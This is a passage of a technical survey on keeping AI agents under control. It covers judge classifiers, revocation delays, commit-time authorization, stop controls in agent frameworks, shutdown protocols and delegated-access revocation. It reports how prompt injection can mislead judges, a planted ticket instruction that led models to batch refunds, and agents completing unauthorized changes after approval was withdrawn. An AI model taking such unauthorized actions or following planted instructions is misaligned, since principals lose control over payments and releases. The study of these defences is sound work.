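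The evidence therefore favours fixed rules wherever someone can state the limit before the agent acts, because a judge will sometimes fail and an attacker can look for those failures. A judge is useful in the remaining cases, where the meaning of the request depends on what the agent discovers while working.

### Choosing what to hide from the judge

Builders can make a judge harder to mislead by withholding untrusted text. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive, or the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action. When Anthropic included the tool results and explanations, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest violations, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

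This doesn't remove the attacker's influence completely, because the agent writes the tool calls. It also hides facts that the judge may need. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. Similarly, a judge designed like Claude Code's couldn't tell that the early payment was early, because the due date is in the invoice record, which is a tool result. Codex's judge could receive the due date, but it could also receive the supplier's email claiming that the payment was urgent.

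Delegation can hide an out-of-scope task. A sub-agent gets its instructions from the main agent, but a judge monitoring the sub-agent would mistake them for a user's request and treat the task as authorized. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the work, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It runs the classifier again when the sub-agent finishes, in case something the sub-agent read has misled it. If the classifier flags the work at that point, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

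### Letting the judge only refuse

The cost of a mistaken approval depends on how the judge and the rules fit together. In the safest arrangement, a call runs only if the rules allow it and the judge approves it. Let *R* be the set of calls that the rules allow and *J* the set that the judge approves. The calls that run are

*R* ∩ *J* ⊆ *R*

This holds whatever *J* contains. Even if an attacker controls the judge completely, the agent can do no more than the rules already allow. Such a judge can also read untrusted material with less risk. In the invoice task, it could read both the due date and the supplier's email. If the email misled the judge, the agent would make a payment that the contract already allowed, to the account in the supplier register. The attacker could also trick the judge into refusing legitimate payments, which would delay the work.

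Most deployed judges have more power than this. Their rules forbid one set of calls, *D*, and allow another, *A*, and the judge decides the rest. A call runs if it is

not in *D*, and either in *A* or approved by the judge

Only the ban on *D* holds regardless of the judge's decision. Antigravity's deny rules work this way and apply in every mode. Codex's judge can let a command leave the sandbox, so a mistaken approval gives the agent access that the sandbox would have blocked. Chrome's critic can only veto the planner's actions, but a variant of it also decides whether the agent may visit a new website. A deterministic check limits the damage from a mistaken approval by allowing addresses written by the model only if they are known and public.

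A ban avoids depending on a classifier's judgement only if a conventional program enforces it. Claude Code has "hard denies", a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, that its classifier should never approve even if the user asks. But the classifier still has to recognise that a particular command would leak a secret. Claude Code's ordinary permission rules don't depend on the classifier, because the program applies them before the classifier runs.

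A rule can also use a judge's output as uncertain evidence. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing a classifier on labelled examples and calculating an upper limit on its failure rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, which accounts for sample size. The monitor uses this limit to bound the risk of the whole action, and blocks the action if the bound exceeds the operator's threshold. In Anthropic's test, about 9 of 52 overeager actions got through, so the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 28%, with 95% confidence.

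That limit applies only to actions like those in the test, and a judge that reads a supplier's email may receive inputs chosen to make it fail. The contract must therefore still cap what the agent can pay.

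## Making a withdrawal take effect before the action does

A cap limits what an agent can pay, but the principal may also need to take back the agent's authority during the task. Suppose the principal learns at 2 pm that one supplier never delivered the goods, and withdraws approval for that payment. The grant expires at 6 pm, too late to stop it. The agent read the approval a minute before the withdrawal and has already prepared the payment, so the money will leave the account unless something checks the approval again before the bank pays.

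Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. In the classic case, a program with special rights checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker makes the file's name point to a different file before the program opens it. With an agent, the gap between the check and the action often lasts seconds, because the harness waits for the model to respond in between.

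In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps in 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged. They merged pairs of calls into single tools so the harness no longer waited for the model in between, which cut the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. However, their automatic detector found at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences.

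The same problem occurs on web pages. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the model was planning. In one task, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. Every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Jiang and colleagues added software that watches the page and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but can't eliminate it, because browsers don't let agents freeze the page.

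This kind of check wouldn't help the principal who withdrew approval for the payment, because the invoice, the amount and the bank details haven't changed.

### How a withdrawal reaches the service

Many services accept OAuth access tokens, which a separate issuer gives to the program. Some tokens are self-contained, meaning the service can verify their permissions and expiry time without contacting the issuer. Such a token keeps working until it expires, even if the issuer has already recorded a withdrawal.

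*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for a program to give up a token. The program sends the token to the issuer, which invalidates it and may invalidate related tokens too. The standard requires issuers to support this for refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. An issuer may therefore stop an agent from renewing its access while its current access token still works. The standard also doesn't define how the issuer should inform a service of the revocation if that service verifies tokens on its own.

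The revocation request comes from the program that holds the token, which is a problem if the principal no longer trusts that program. A draft standard by Parecki (2026), *Global Token Revocation*, would let a security tool or identity provider ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens.

Live lookup avoids the wait for expiry. The service sends each token it receives to the issuer to check whether the token is active. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, explains that "active" usually means the issuer created the token, it hasn't expired and nobody has revoked it. Every call then needs an extra request, and the service can't check tokens if the issuer is down. A token could also be revoked in the short gap between the issuer's response and the action.

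With pushed signals, the issuer notifies services when something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines separate message types for a revoked session, a changed permission in a token, a changed password and a higher risk level. A message can include the time of the change as well as the time of sending. In the specification's example, the two are 168 seconds apart.

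Microsoft uses this profile for Exchange, Teams and SharePoint. Its access tokens normally last one hour. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. With pushed signals, tokens can last up to 28 hours, and a revocation usually takes effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day, so an administrator who needs a faster result has to revoke the user's sessions.

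### How many calls can follow a revocation

If a service keeps accepting a token for *T* seconds after the revocation, and the agent makes a call every *s* seconds, the agent can make up to

*N* = *T* / *s*

further calls. With a ten-minute token and a call every three seconds, that is 600 / 3 = 200 calls. This is the worst case, in which the revocation comes just after the issuer created the token. If revocations are equally likely at any point in the token's life, the average is 100. The table applies the formula to other delays:

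| Situation | Time until the service refuses | Calls, at one every 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute token, no contact with the issuer | Up to 10 minutes | 200 |
| One-hour token, no contact with the issuer | Up to 1 hour | 1,200 |
| Pushed signal that takes 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 300 |
| 28-hour token, signal never arrives | Up to 28 hours | 33,600 |
| Live lookup for every call | Almost none | Any call that has already passed the lookup |

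Pushed signals make long tokens acceptable only if the signals arrive. As with leases, a short token still expires if the signal gets lost.

The task contract can also limit what the extra calls achieve. If the payment service enforces one payment per invoice, 200 calls for three invoices can produce at most three payments. An agent that reads a mailbox has no such limit, since each call may reveal another message.

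### When a delivered revocation has no effect

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, show that a revocation can arrive and still not stop anything. They divide its progress into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway that might accept the old authority starts refusing it.
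6. No forbidden effect occurs during a set period.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues had an identity server send revocations to two receivers, each of which served four tool gateways. A network fault then cut off one receiver from its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the identity server had no sign of a problem. Of the 225 calls in total, 112 were assigned to the four cut-off gateways, which let all of them through, and each call changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When they repaired the connection, the gateways refused every call.

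About half the calls got through, but that share follows from how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways and doesn't indicate how often such faults occur. The experiment does establish that the first four stages look identical whether or not the gateways are enforcing the revocation, so a report based on those stages alone can't confirm that the revocation worked.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live agent running GPT-4.1 mini. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and none had any effect. When the revocation didn't reach the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls, which produced 145 changes. The agent completed few of its tasks in either case, but it could still change things without completing them.

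The identity server could also let receivers collect messages themselves, but this doesn't necessarily fix the fault, because the server treated an acknowledged message as delivered and stopped offering it. Retries have to depend on whether the gateways have confirmed enforcement. Liu and colleagues suggest pausing consequential calls, or checking each one with the issuer, until the gateways confirm.

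### What commit-time authorization requires

Faster signals shorten the gap, but a withdrawal can still arrive just after the last check. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes making the final check part of the action itself. Under commit-time authorization, a service makes a change only if at least one complete justification covers that exact change at the commit point. The justification has to supply five things:

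| Requirement | Meaning | Example for an invoice payment |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone with authority has approved this exact effect and hasn't withdrawn the approval | The principal's approval of the payment |
| Current facts | The facts on which the approval depends still hold | The invoice record hasn't changed since the approval |
| Finished dependencies | Any steps that had to come first are complete | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
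| Match with the exact effect | The request has the approved target, operation and content | The account and amount are the approved ones |
| Valid path | The run or branch of work that makes the request may still act | The principal hasn't cancelled this run |

Every policy must require the grant and the match, and the other three where relevant. Each piece of evidence comes from whoever is responsible for it, so the approval service reports on the grant and the accounting system on the invoice.

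### Why the evidence must belong together

Checking the five requirements one at a time isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket whose version number goes up whenever its contents change. Someone gives approval 3 for a change when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the change at that version. The owner later revokes approval 4 but not approval 3.

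| | Is the grant live? | Does it apply to the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, given at version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, given at version 8 | No | Yes |

A program that looks for a live grant finds approval 3. If it then looks separately for evidence about version 8, it finds the evidence that came with approval 4. Both are authentic and up to date, so the program allows the change, although no current approval covers the ticket as it now stands.

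The error lies in the order of the logic. Let *J* be a justification and *i* one of the requirements. The faulty program tests whether

for every *i*, there is a *J* that satisfies *i*

while commit-time authorization demands that

there is a *J* that satisfies every *i*

To enforce this, each piece of evidence carries the identifier of its justification, and the program rejects any combination with different identifiers. An outdated approval doesn't block a change that a live approval supports. If approval 4 were still live, the change could go ahead on that approval alone, despite the outdated approval 3. Santos-Grueiro demonstrates the mix-up only in constructed cases, not in a deployed product.

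### CommitGate and approvals held elsewhere

Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, sits in front of the service that makes the change. The agent can pass along the identifiers of possible justifications, but trusted software collects the signed evidence directly from its owners. CommitGate refuses the request unless it finds one complete justification. This check is provisional, so the service checks again in the same indivisible step as the change, for example inside a database transaction that also locks the approval record. A withdrawal then takes effect either before that step, in which case the service refuses the change, or after the change is complete.

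This works only if one system controls both the approval and the resource. A bank can't lock a record in its customer's approval system while it makes a payment. In such cases, the approval service issues a reservation, which authorizes one exact change, works once and expires quickly. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step.

Santos-Grueiro compared this arrangement with simpler checks in 300 runs, in which the approval and the ticket belonged to separate services:

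| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Ticket version only | Change made | Change made |
| Approval and version, followed by a separate write | Refused | Change made |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

All the methods allowed the change when the approval was current. In the last row, the second withdrawal came after CommitGate's early check but before the approval service issued the reservation. A withdrawal after that point would have come too late, because a reservation stays valid until it expires. If it lasts τ seconds and each computer's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the service can still use it up to

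τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issued it. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. The reservation covers only one change, so the principal risks one unwanted payment instead of 200 unwanted calls. Stopping even that payment would require reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a commit coordinated between both services.

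According to Santos-Grueiro's comparison, the CONTINUITY system issues a permit and later rechecks whether it has been revoked, but would still apply a permit for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had changed to version 8. Wu and colleagues' system also uses single-use grants and checks them again at the moment of use. In each of 100 trials, a revocation and an attempt to use the grant arrived at the same time, and the system ended in a valid state. The trials used a single in-memory store, so they don't cover the harder case of separate services.

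### Approvals that didn't cover the action

Santos-Grueiro examined security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code to find out whether the problem occurs in practice. In 17 cases that the vendors have since fixed, an approval did not cover what the agent did.

Only five of these were races in which something changed after the approval. In one, the user approved a script, and the product still ran it after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered the action. For example, Cursor's installation dialog hid some of a command's arguments from the person approving it, and Claude Code could install a plugin's latest version from a branch when the user had approved a specific earlier one. Preventing these 12 cases required checking the action's exact effect. Faster revocation wouldn't have helped, because nobody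 had withdrawn anything.

OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17 advisories, so the sample is weak evidence of how common the fault is across products. But the underlying design is widespread. LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit, both used to build agents, run an approved call without checking whether the approval still holds.

### What agents do when they lose approval

An agent could in principle notice the withdrawal and stop on its own. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks, such as updating a record. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorized change when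 nothing blocked it:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because its provider's filters refused some of the requests.

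The numbers in the first column are high because the agents usually didn't know about the change, not because they ignored the rule. In 22 of the 36 runs planned for each model, the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools would have revealed the change if it had looked again, but most models usually didn't. A notice almost eliminated the problem for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12.

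Notices are therefore worth sending, but they can't replace the final check. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice happened because it had requested the change in the same step as the preparation, before the notice could arrive. A stronger model can also receive a notice too late.

Ordinary measures of success don't reveal the problem. On three tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent changed the account. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

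### Coding agents with a safe alternative

In a second study, agents had a longer job. They had to fix an old bug in Requests, a Python library, test the fix and publish it to production. After the agent had read its permission to publish to production, the approval service withdrew that permission without telling the agent. The instructions named a fallback, publishing to a staging area that had its own approval.

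GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted two such tasks twice, for 12 runs per condition. When the publishing service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, all 12 unauthorized versions reached production, and the code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval at the commit point, no unauthorized version reached production. After the refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. In runs where the approval remained in force, the service accepted all 12 production releases.

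Nothing unauthorized reached production, which follows from the design of the check. The more informative finding is that a last-moment refusal didn't ruin the job, though the agents might have done worse without explicit instructions about the fallback. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step under any condition, so their runs provide little evidence about recovery.

### Delay and lost work

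The median time for CommitGate's early check was 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than for a simpler program that made the same decision. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. That is short compared with the seconds an agent may spend waiting for its model.

The larger drawback is that some approved changes are refused. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded each time, because its change gave the record a new version and made the other 15 approvals outdated. A single agent can also cause this problem. In a test with LangChain, all five models requested two changes to a ticket in one message, and a reviewer approved both at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the service refused the second.

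If a policy ties an approval to the whole record, an edit to an unrelated field invalidates the approval and causes a needless refusal. Tying the approval to only the relevant fields avoids this, but the policy's author then has to know which fields matter.

Like any short grant, a reservation may expire before the service can use it. On separate cloud machines, with 16 programs changing different records, about 97% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and all within one second.

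### What the guarantee assumes

Santos-Grueiro verified with the Lean proof checker that, in a formal model, every change the service makes has a complete and current justification. The model assumes that the services issuing evidence are honest. In particular, they must never reuse an identifier, and the evidence for an approval must identify the version that was current when the owner gave it. If an issuer paired approval 3 with version 8, the mix-up in the ticket example would pass the check. The prototypes with separate approval and ticket services don't fully meet this condition, so that part of the proof doesn't apply to them.

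The policy also has to list every fact that matters. In 14 of the 17 advisories, the missing check was one that this scheme requires in every policy. In the other three, including the rewritten script, the scheme would have helped only if the policy's author had listed the relevant fact.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if every action goes through a service that can check the authority and make the change in one step. A builder who controls the database can arrange this. If an outside service doesn't accept reservations or conditional requests, a gateway can only check just before it sends the request, so it will miss a withdrawal that arrives between the check and the action. The same gap exists when an agent clicks buttons on someone else's website.

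Even a perfect check can stop only changes that haven't happened yet and that still go to the service for approval. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may already have used its token to start a job that never presents the token again.

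## Stopping a run and the work it has handed on

Revoking a token can't stop a job that no longer needs it, so an operator may try to stop the run itself. Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, offer controls for this. An approval step pauses the run until a person decides, cancellation ends it on request, and a timeout ends it after a set period. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six widely used frameworks and found that all six let some effects through after a stop.

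### What people expect a stop to do

Khan sets out four conditions that an operator would expect these controls to meet:

| Event | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The run pauses for approval | No action under the operator's control takes effect before the decision |
| A person rejects an action | The action never takes effect |
| The run resumes after a pause | Each action takes effect at most once |
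| The run is cancelled or times out | Once the caller learns of the stop, nothing more from the run takes effect |

The conditions apply at the commit point, so a tool may keep computing after a cancellation as long as it changes nothing outside. Khan inferred the conditions from the controls' names, the frameworks' documentation and advice to developers. No framework formally guarantees all four, so some of the failures may be deliberate design choices, but even those mislead an operator who clicks "reject".

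### Four ways a stop can fail

Khan tested the frameworks with small programs that used ordinary functions instead of a language model. Each program recorded when an effect happened, which showed whether it came before or after the stop.

The most serious failure occurs when a workflow runs two branches at once. Suppose one branch asks a person to approve a refund while another emails the customer to confirm it. The approval step pauses only its own branch, so the email goes out while the person is still deciding, and rejecting the refund can't recall it. A faster decision wouldn't help, because the email goes out before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver the decision. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects scheduled for the same step as the pause went ahead, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

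Effects can also repeat when a run resumes. According to its documentation, LangGraph restarts the paused step from the beginning, so a payment made earlier in that step is made again. Three other frameworks avoid this repetition by saving completed work.

The remaining failures happen when a tool keeps running after a cancellation or a timeout. Python can interrupt a tool written to give up control at certain points, but not one that runs in a separate thread. The framework reports that the run has stopped, but the tool still finishes and sends its message. JavaScript can't reliably interrupt either kind of tool.

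| Framework | Parallel action runs during the approval pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
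| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the timeout error arrives only afterwards |

The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. OpenAI's toolkit passed the timeout test partly because it doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt.

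Developers sometimes suggest Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, as a remedy. In Khan's tests, it prevented repeated effects, but a parallel action still ran during a pause for approval. Tools could also act after a cancellation or timeout, although a tool that regularly reported to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped.

### How often models trigger the approval failure

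An action can take effect during an approval pause only if the agent starts several actions together. To test whether real models do this, Khan gave four models three tasks that had often produced such batches in earlier tests. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), an action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while a DeepSeek model had none.

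Whenever a model requested the consequential action in the same batch as other calls, the action took effect before the approval decision. This follows largely from the design of Khan's test, which put the approval step and the consequential action on separate branches of the workflow. The 18% therefore measures how often these models produced a risky batch on tasks chosen to provoke one, not how often deployed agents leak.

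Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on ordinary customer service tasks from τ-bench. The models often looked up several things at once but usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup, the combination Khan counted in other tests. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did.

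Whether a model batches its actions depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also encourage batching. A support ticket with a planted instruction led GPT-4o to request a refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models may behave differently, but none of the tested frameworks would stop a model that batched its actions.

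Khan also found 13 public reports of related problems. Eight involved repeated effects or failed cancellations. The other five involved several approvals pending at once, but none of those five described an action that ran while someone was deciding.

### SoundGate

A framework could prevent the approval failure by holding back every branch that might have an effect, but less would then run in parallel. It could instead check each effect just before the commit point. Khan's repair, SoundGate, makes this check from a separate program, so it doesn't depend on how the framework schedules its work.

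Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the identifier of the run, a name for the action and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
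5. Otherwise, release it.

In the refund example, SoundGate would hold the confirmation email if the developer had marked it as needing approval. Other branches could keep looking things up. A thread that survived a cancellation could finish its work, but SoundGate would refuse its request to act.

The duplicate check works only if an action keeps the same name when the framework repeats it. "Refund for order 81" would work, but a new random identifier on each attempt would let the refund through twice. If two different actions share a name, SoundGate refuses the second, which at least makes the mistake visible.

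None of the 1,200 live runs leaked with SoundGate in place, and SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. In 20 τ-bench episodes with immediate approval, it also released all 20 legitimate changes the agent requested, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds each. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, raises the typical delay to 7 to 11 milliseconds.

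Khan proved that the safety rules hold for a formal model of SoundGate's decision logic, then compared the model with the real program over 12 million random operations and found no differences. Earlier checks had exposed two bugs. In one, an agent could resubmit a held action marked as not needing approval, and SoundGate would release it. A later approval of the original request would release the action again.

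These results hold only if every effect passes through SoundGate. The Python code that connects a tool to it is 22 lines long, but a developer has to find every tool that needs it. Khan also used operating-system rules to block network connections that bypassed SoundGate, so a tool the developer missed fails with an error instead of acting unchecked. Effects through shared files or memory need separate restrictions. If SoundGate is unavailable, tools must refuse to act, so an outage halts the agent's consequential work.

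SoundGate can't recall an action it has released. If that action placed a job in another company's queue, cancelling the run won't remove the job.

### When three signs of stopping are not enough

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that hands work to a remote worker. The agent puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its process has ended. All three steps succeed, but the message is still in the queue, and the worker can use it to turn the reservation into a purchase or another lasting effect.

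An ended process, a revoked token or an acknowledged cancellation does not show that all the work has stopped. The job may continue on another computer, and the agent may have used the token to create other credentials before it was revoked. An acknowledged cancellation may still be only a request. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, both let a service acknowledge a cancellation before all the underlying work has stopped.

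The paper proposes a shutdown that follows the authority behind the work. It begins with a "cut", which permanently records that the original grant is no longer valid. From then on, nobody can use that grant to issue new authority or pass it on. The cut also freezes a list of the services that may hold related work and of the messages already sent between them. The cut doesn't stop work that a service has already received.

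Stopping that work requires a fence at each service. When a service receives notice of the cut, it records the fence in its own log and refuses any later action that relies on the old grant. Any actions it accepted before the fence stand, even if it accepted them after the cut, but it must provide a receipt for each one. Using each service's own log avoids comparing the exact timing of events on different computers.

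Messages between services need separate accounting. One service might report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another might report an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both reports would be true, and both would miss the message. The protocol therefore gives every message a unique identifier. Let *S* be the identifiers of the messages that services report sending under the old grant, *T* the list frozen at the cut, and *R* the identifiers of messages with a recorded outcome. The accounts balance only if

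*S* = *T* = *R*

and each message has exactly one outcome. Either a listed service accepted it, a fence rejected it or it expired under an enforced deadline. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

The shutdown can end with three answers:

| Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stopped | Every listed service has a fence, and the records account for all work and messages under the old grant |
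| Not stopped | The records show work that could still act, an unaccounted-for message or an action that a service accepted after its fence |
| Cannot tell | Some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and no record proves that work remains |

The third answer is necessary because some services offer no way to inspect a job, block it or confirm that it has ended. From outside, a finished job may look the same as one that will act later. Waiting longer doesn't resolve this unless the service enforces an expiry time, so the protocol never treats a missing reply or a timeout as proof that a job has stopped. If a service stays unreachable, the operator may never get a definite answer.

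"Stopped" means only that the old grant can cause no new effects at the listed services. Stopping a run doesn't undo earlier effects, and programs may continue under other grants. The guarantee assumes that the list of services is complete, that their records are accurate, and that every relevant action passes through a fence.

The paper tests the protocol on 17 cases, including three versions of the same situation. In each version, the worker acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out an action that it had already scheduled:

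| Steps taken | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and a cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |

The fence was responsible for the difference, and it also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded its records before the cut. All 17 cases ended as expected, and two cases with missing evidence correctly produced "cannot tell". A separate checking program reached the same result in all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that had been altered to conceal errors.

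These tests used a local ledger and simulated effects, with no real outside services. They show that the program follows its rules, but not that existing queues, banks or agent platforms can provide the required fences and receipts. Without those, an operator will often get the result "cannot tell".

### Deciding who else loses access

If the agent has passed its access to others, the principal also has to decide what happens to them. In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three choices, which give eight combinations. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, explain them and turn them into working rules. Suppose principal A revokes access that it gave to agent B, and B has passed that access to agent C:

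| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How far the revocation spreads | Local: C keeps its access | Global: C loses its access unless it has another valid source |
| What happens to B's access from other sources | Weak: B keeps it | Strong: B also loses access from anyone whose own authority depends on A |
| How long it lasts | Delete: the grant is removed | Negative: the grant is blocked, and A can restore it later |

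In a weak local deletion, A deletes B's grant. If B can then no longer pass on access, the system also deletes B's grants to others and reissues them directly from A. Cramer and colleagues give the example of an employee who moves to another job after giving colleagues access, which they should keep. If the employee has abused the access, the system may need to revoke all access that came from the employee.

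The same distinction applies to agents. An operator who replaces a working agent may want its sub-agents to continue, but one who suspects a prompt injection would usually choose a global revocation. A negative revocation is useful during an investigation because the operator can restore the original grants if the suspicion proves wrong.

### Withdrawing one grant among several

A global revocation has to find every agent that depends on the withdrawn grant without cutting off any that has another source of authority. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines which agents to cut off when they work across several organisations. It represents each grant as an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. An agent is authorized if at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point.

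Let *G* be the graph of all grants, *e* the withdrawn grant and reach(*G*) the set of agents that a chain can reach. The agents that should lose authority are

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

where the backslash means "except for". These are the agents for which every chain used *e*. In Hagström's terms, the result matches a weak global deletion.

Suppose agents A and B each authorize C, and C authorizes D. If A withdraws its grant, C and D keep their authority through B, so *T*(*e*) is empty. A simpler system that revokes C and everything below it would interrupt C and D unnecessarily. A system can also revoke too little. If only A authorizes C, and D belongs to another company, both C and D should lose authority when A withdraws its grant, but a system that searches only the records of A's company would miss D.

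A program can also miss agents it should revoke when several grants are withdrawn at once. If A and B both withdraw their grants to C, and the program checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, C keeps its authority because each check still counts the other grant. The program has to remove both grants from the graph before it checks which agents are still connected. In nearly 40,000 simulated batches, checking the withdrawals separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

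Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of LangGraph workflows, 20 for each of 25 combinations of workflow and input. In 320 selected withdrawals, an agent had a second source of authority. In every case, VERA preserved the agent, whereas revoking everything below the withdrawn grant removed it. These results largely follow from VERA's definition, which was also the standard of correctness. More usefully, 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with more than one source of authority, so shared agents can arise in ordinary workflow designs, although the researchers chose the workflows.

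An outside company can check VERA's result without asking a central service. It receives a signed, unrevoked chain for every agent that keeps its authority, and a signed list of all the grants accepted by every agent that loses it, so nobody can secretly leave out a surviving grant. In a simulated network of 2,000 agents, this check took about half a second. The company needs to run it only when a revocation arrives, not before every tool call.

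VERA assumes that any single chain is enough to preserve authority. If C needs approval from both A and B, losing either should end its authority, but the formula would wrongly let C keep it. VERA also doesn't deliver the revocation to the services that must enforce it.

### Keeping shared work under another grant

Sometimes an agent should keep its authority but stop some of its unfinished work. If C still has a grant from B, VERA leaves C authorized. But C may have queued a job on A's behalf, and B's grant for other work shouldn't let C finish that job.

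*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* handles this by recording which grants would justify each job and which one the job is using. If either A's or B's grant would be sufficient, the alternatives are

{A}, {B}

The job can continue after A's revocation only if it switches to B's grant. The system checks that B's grant is still valid and covers exactly the same remaining work, then makes the switch in a single step and records it. The job can't use the switch to gain a new target or a larger budget. If the job needs both grants, there is only one set:

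{A, B}

If a job needs grants from both A and B, removing A's leaves it without enough authority, even though B's is still valid. The test suite included one job that could use either grant and one that needed both. The first continued after switching to B's current grant, and the second was refused when it presented only B's.

### When other people don't know about the revocation

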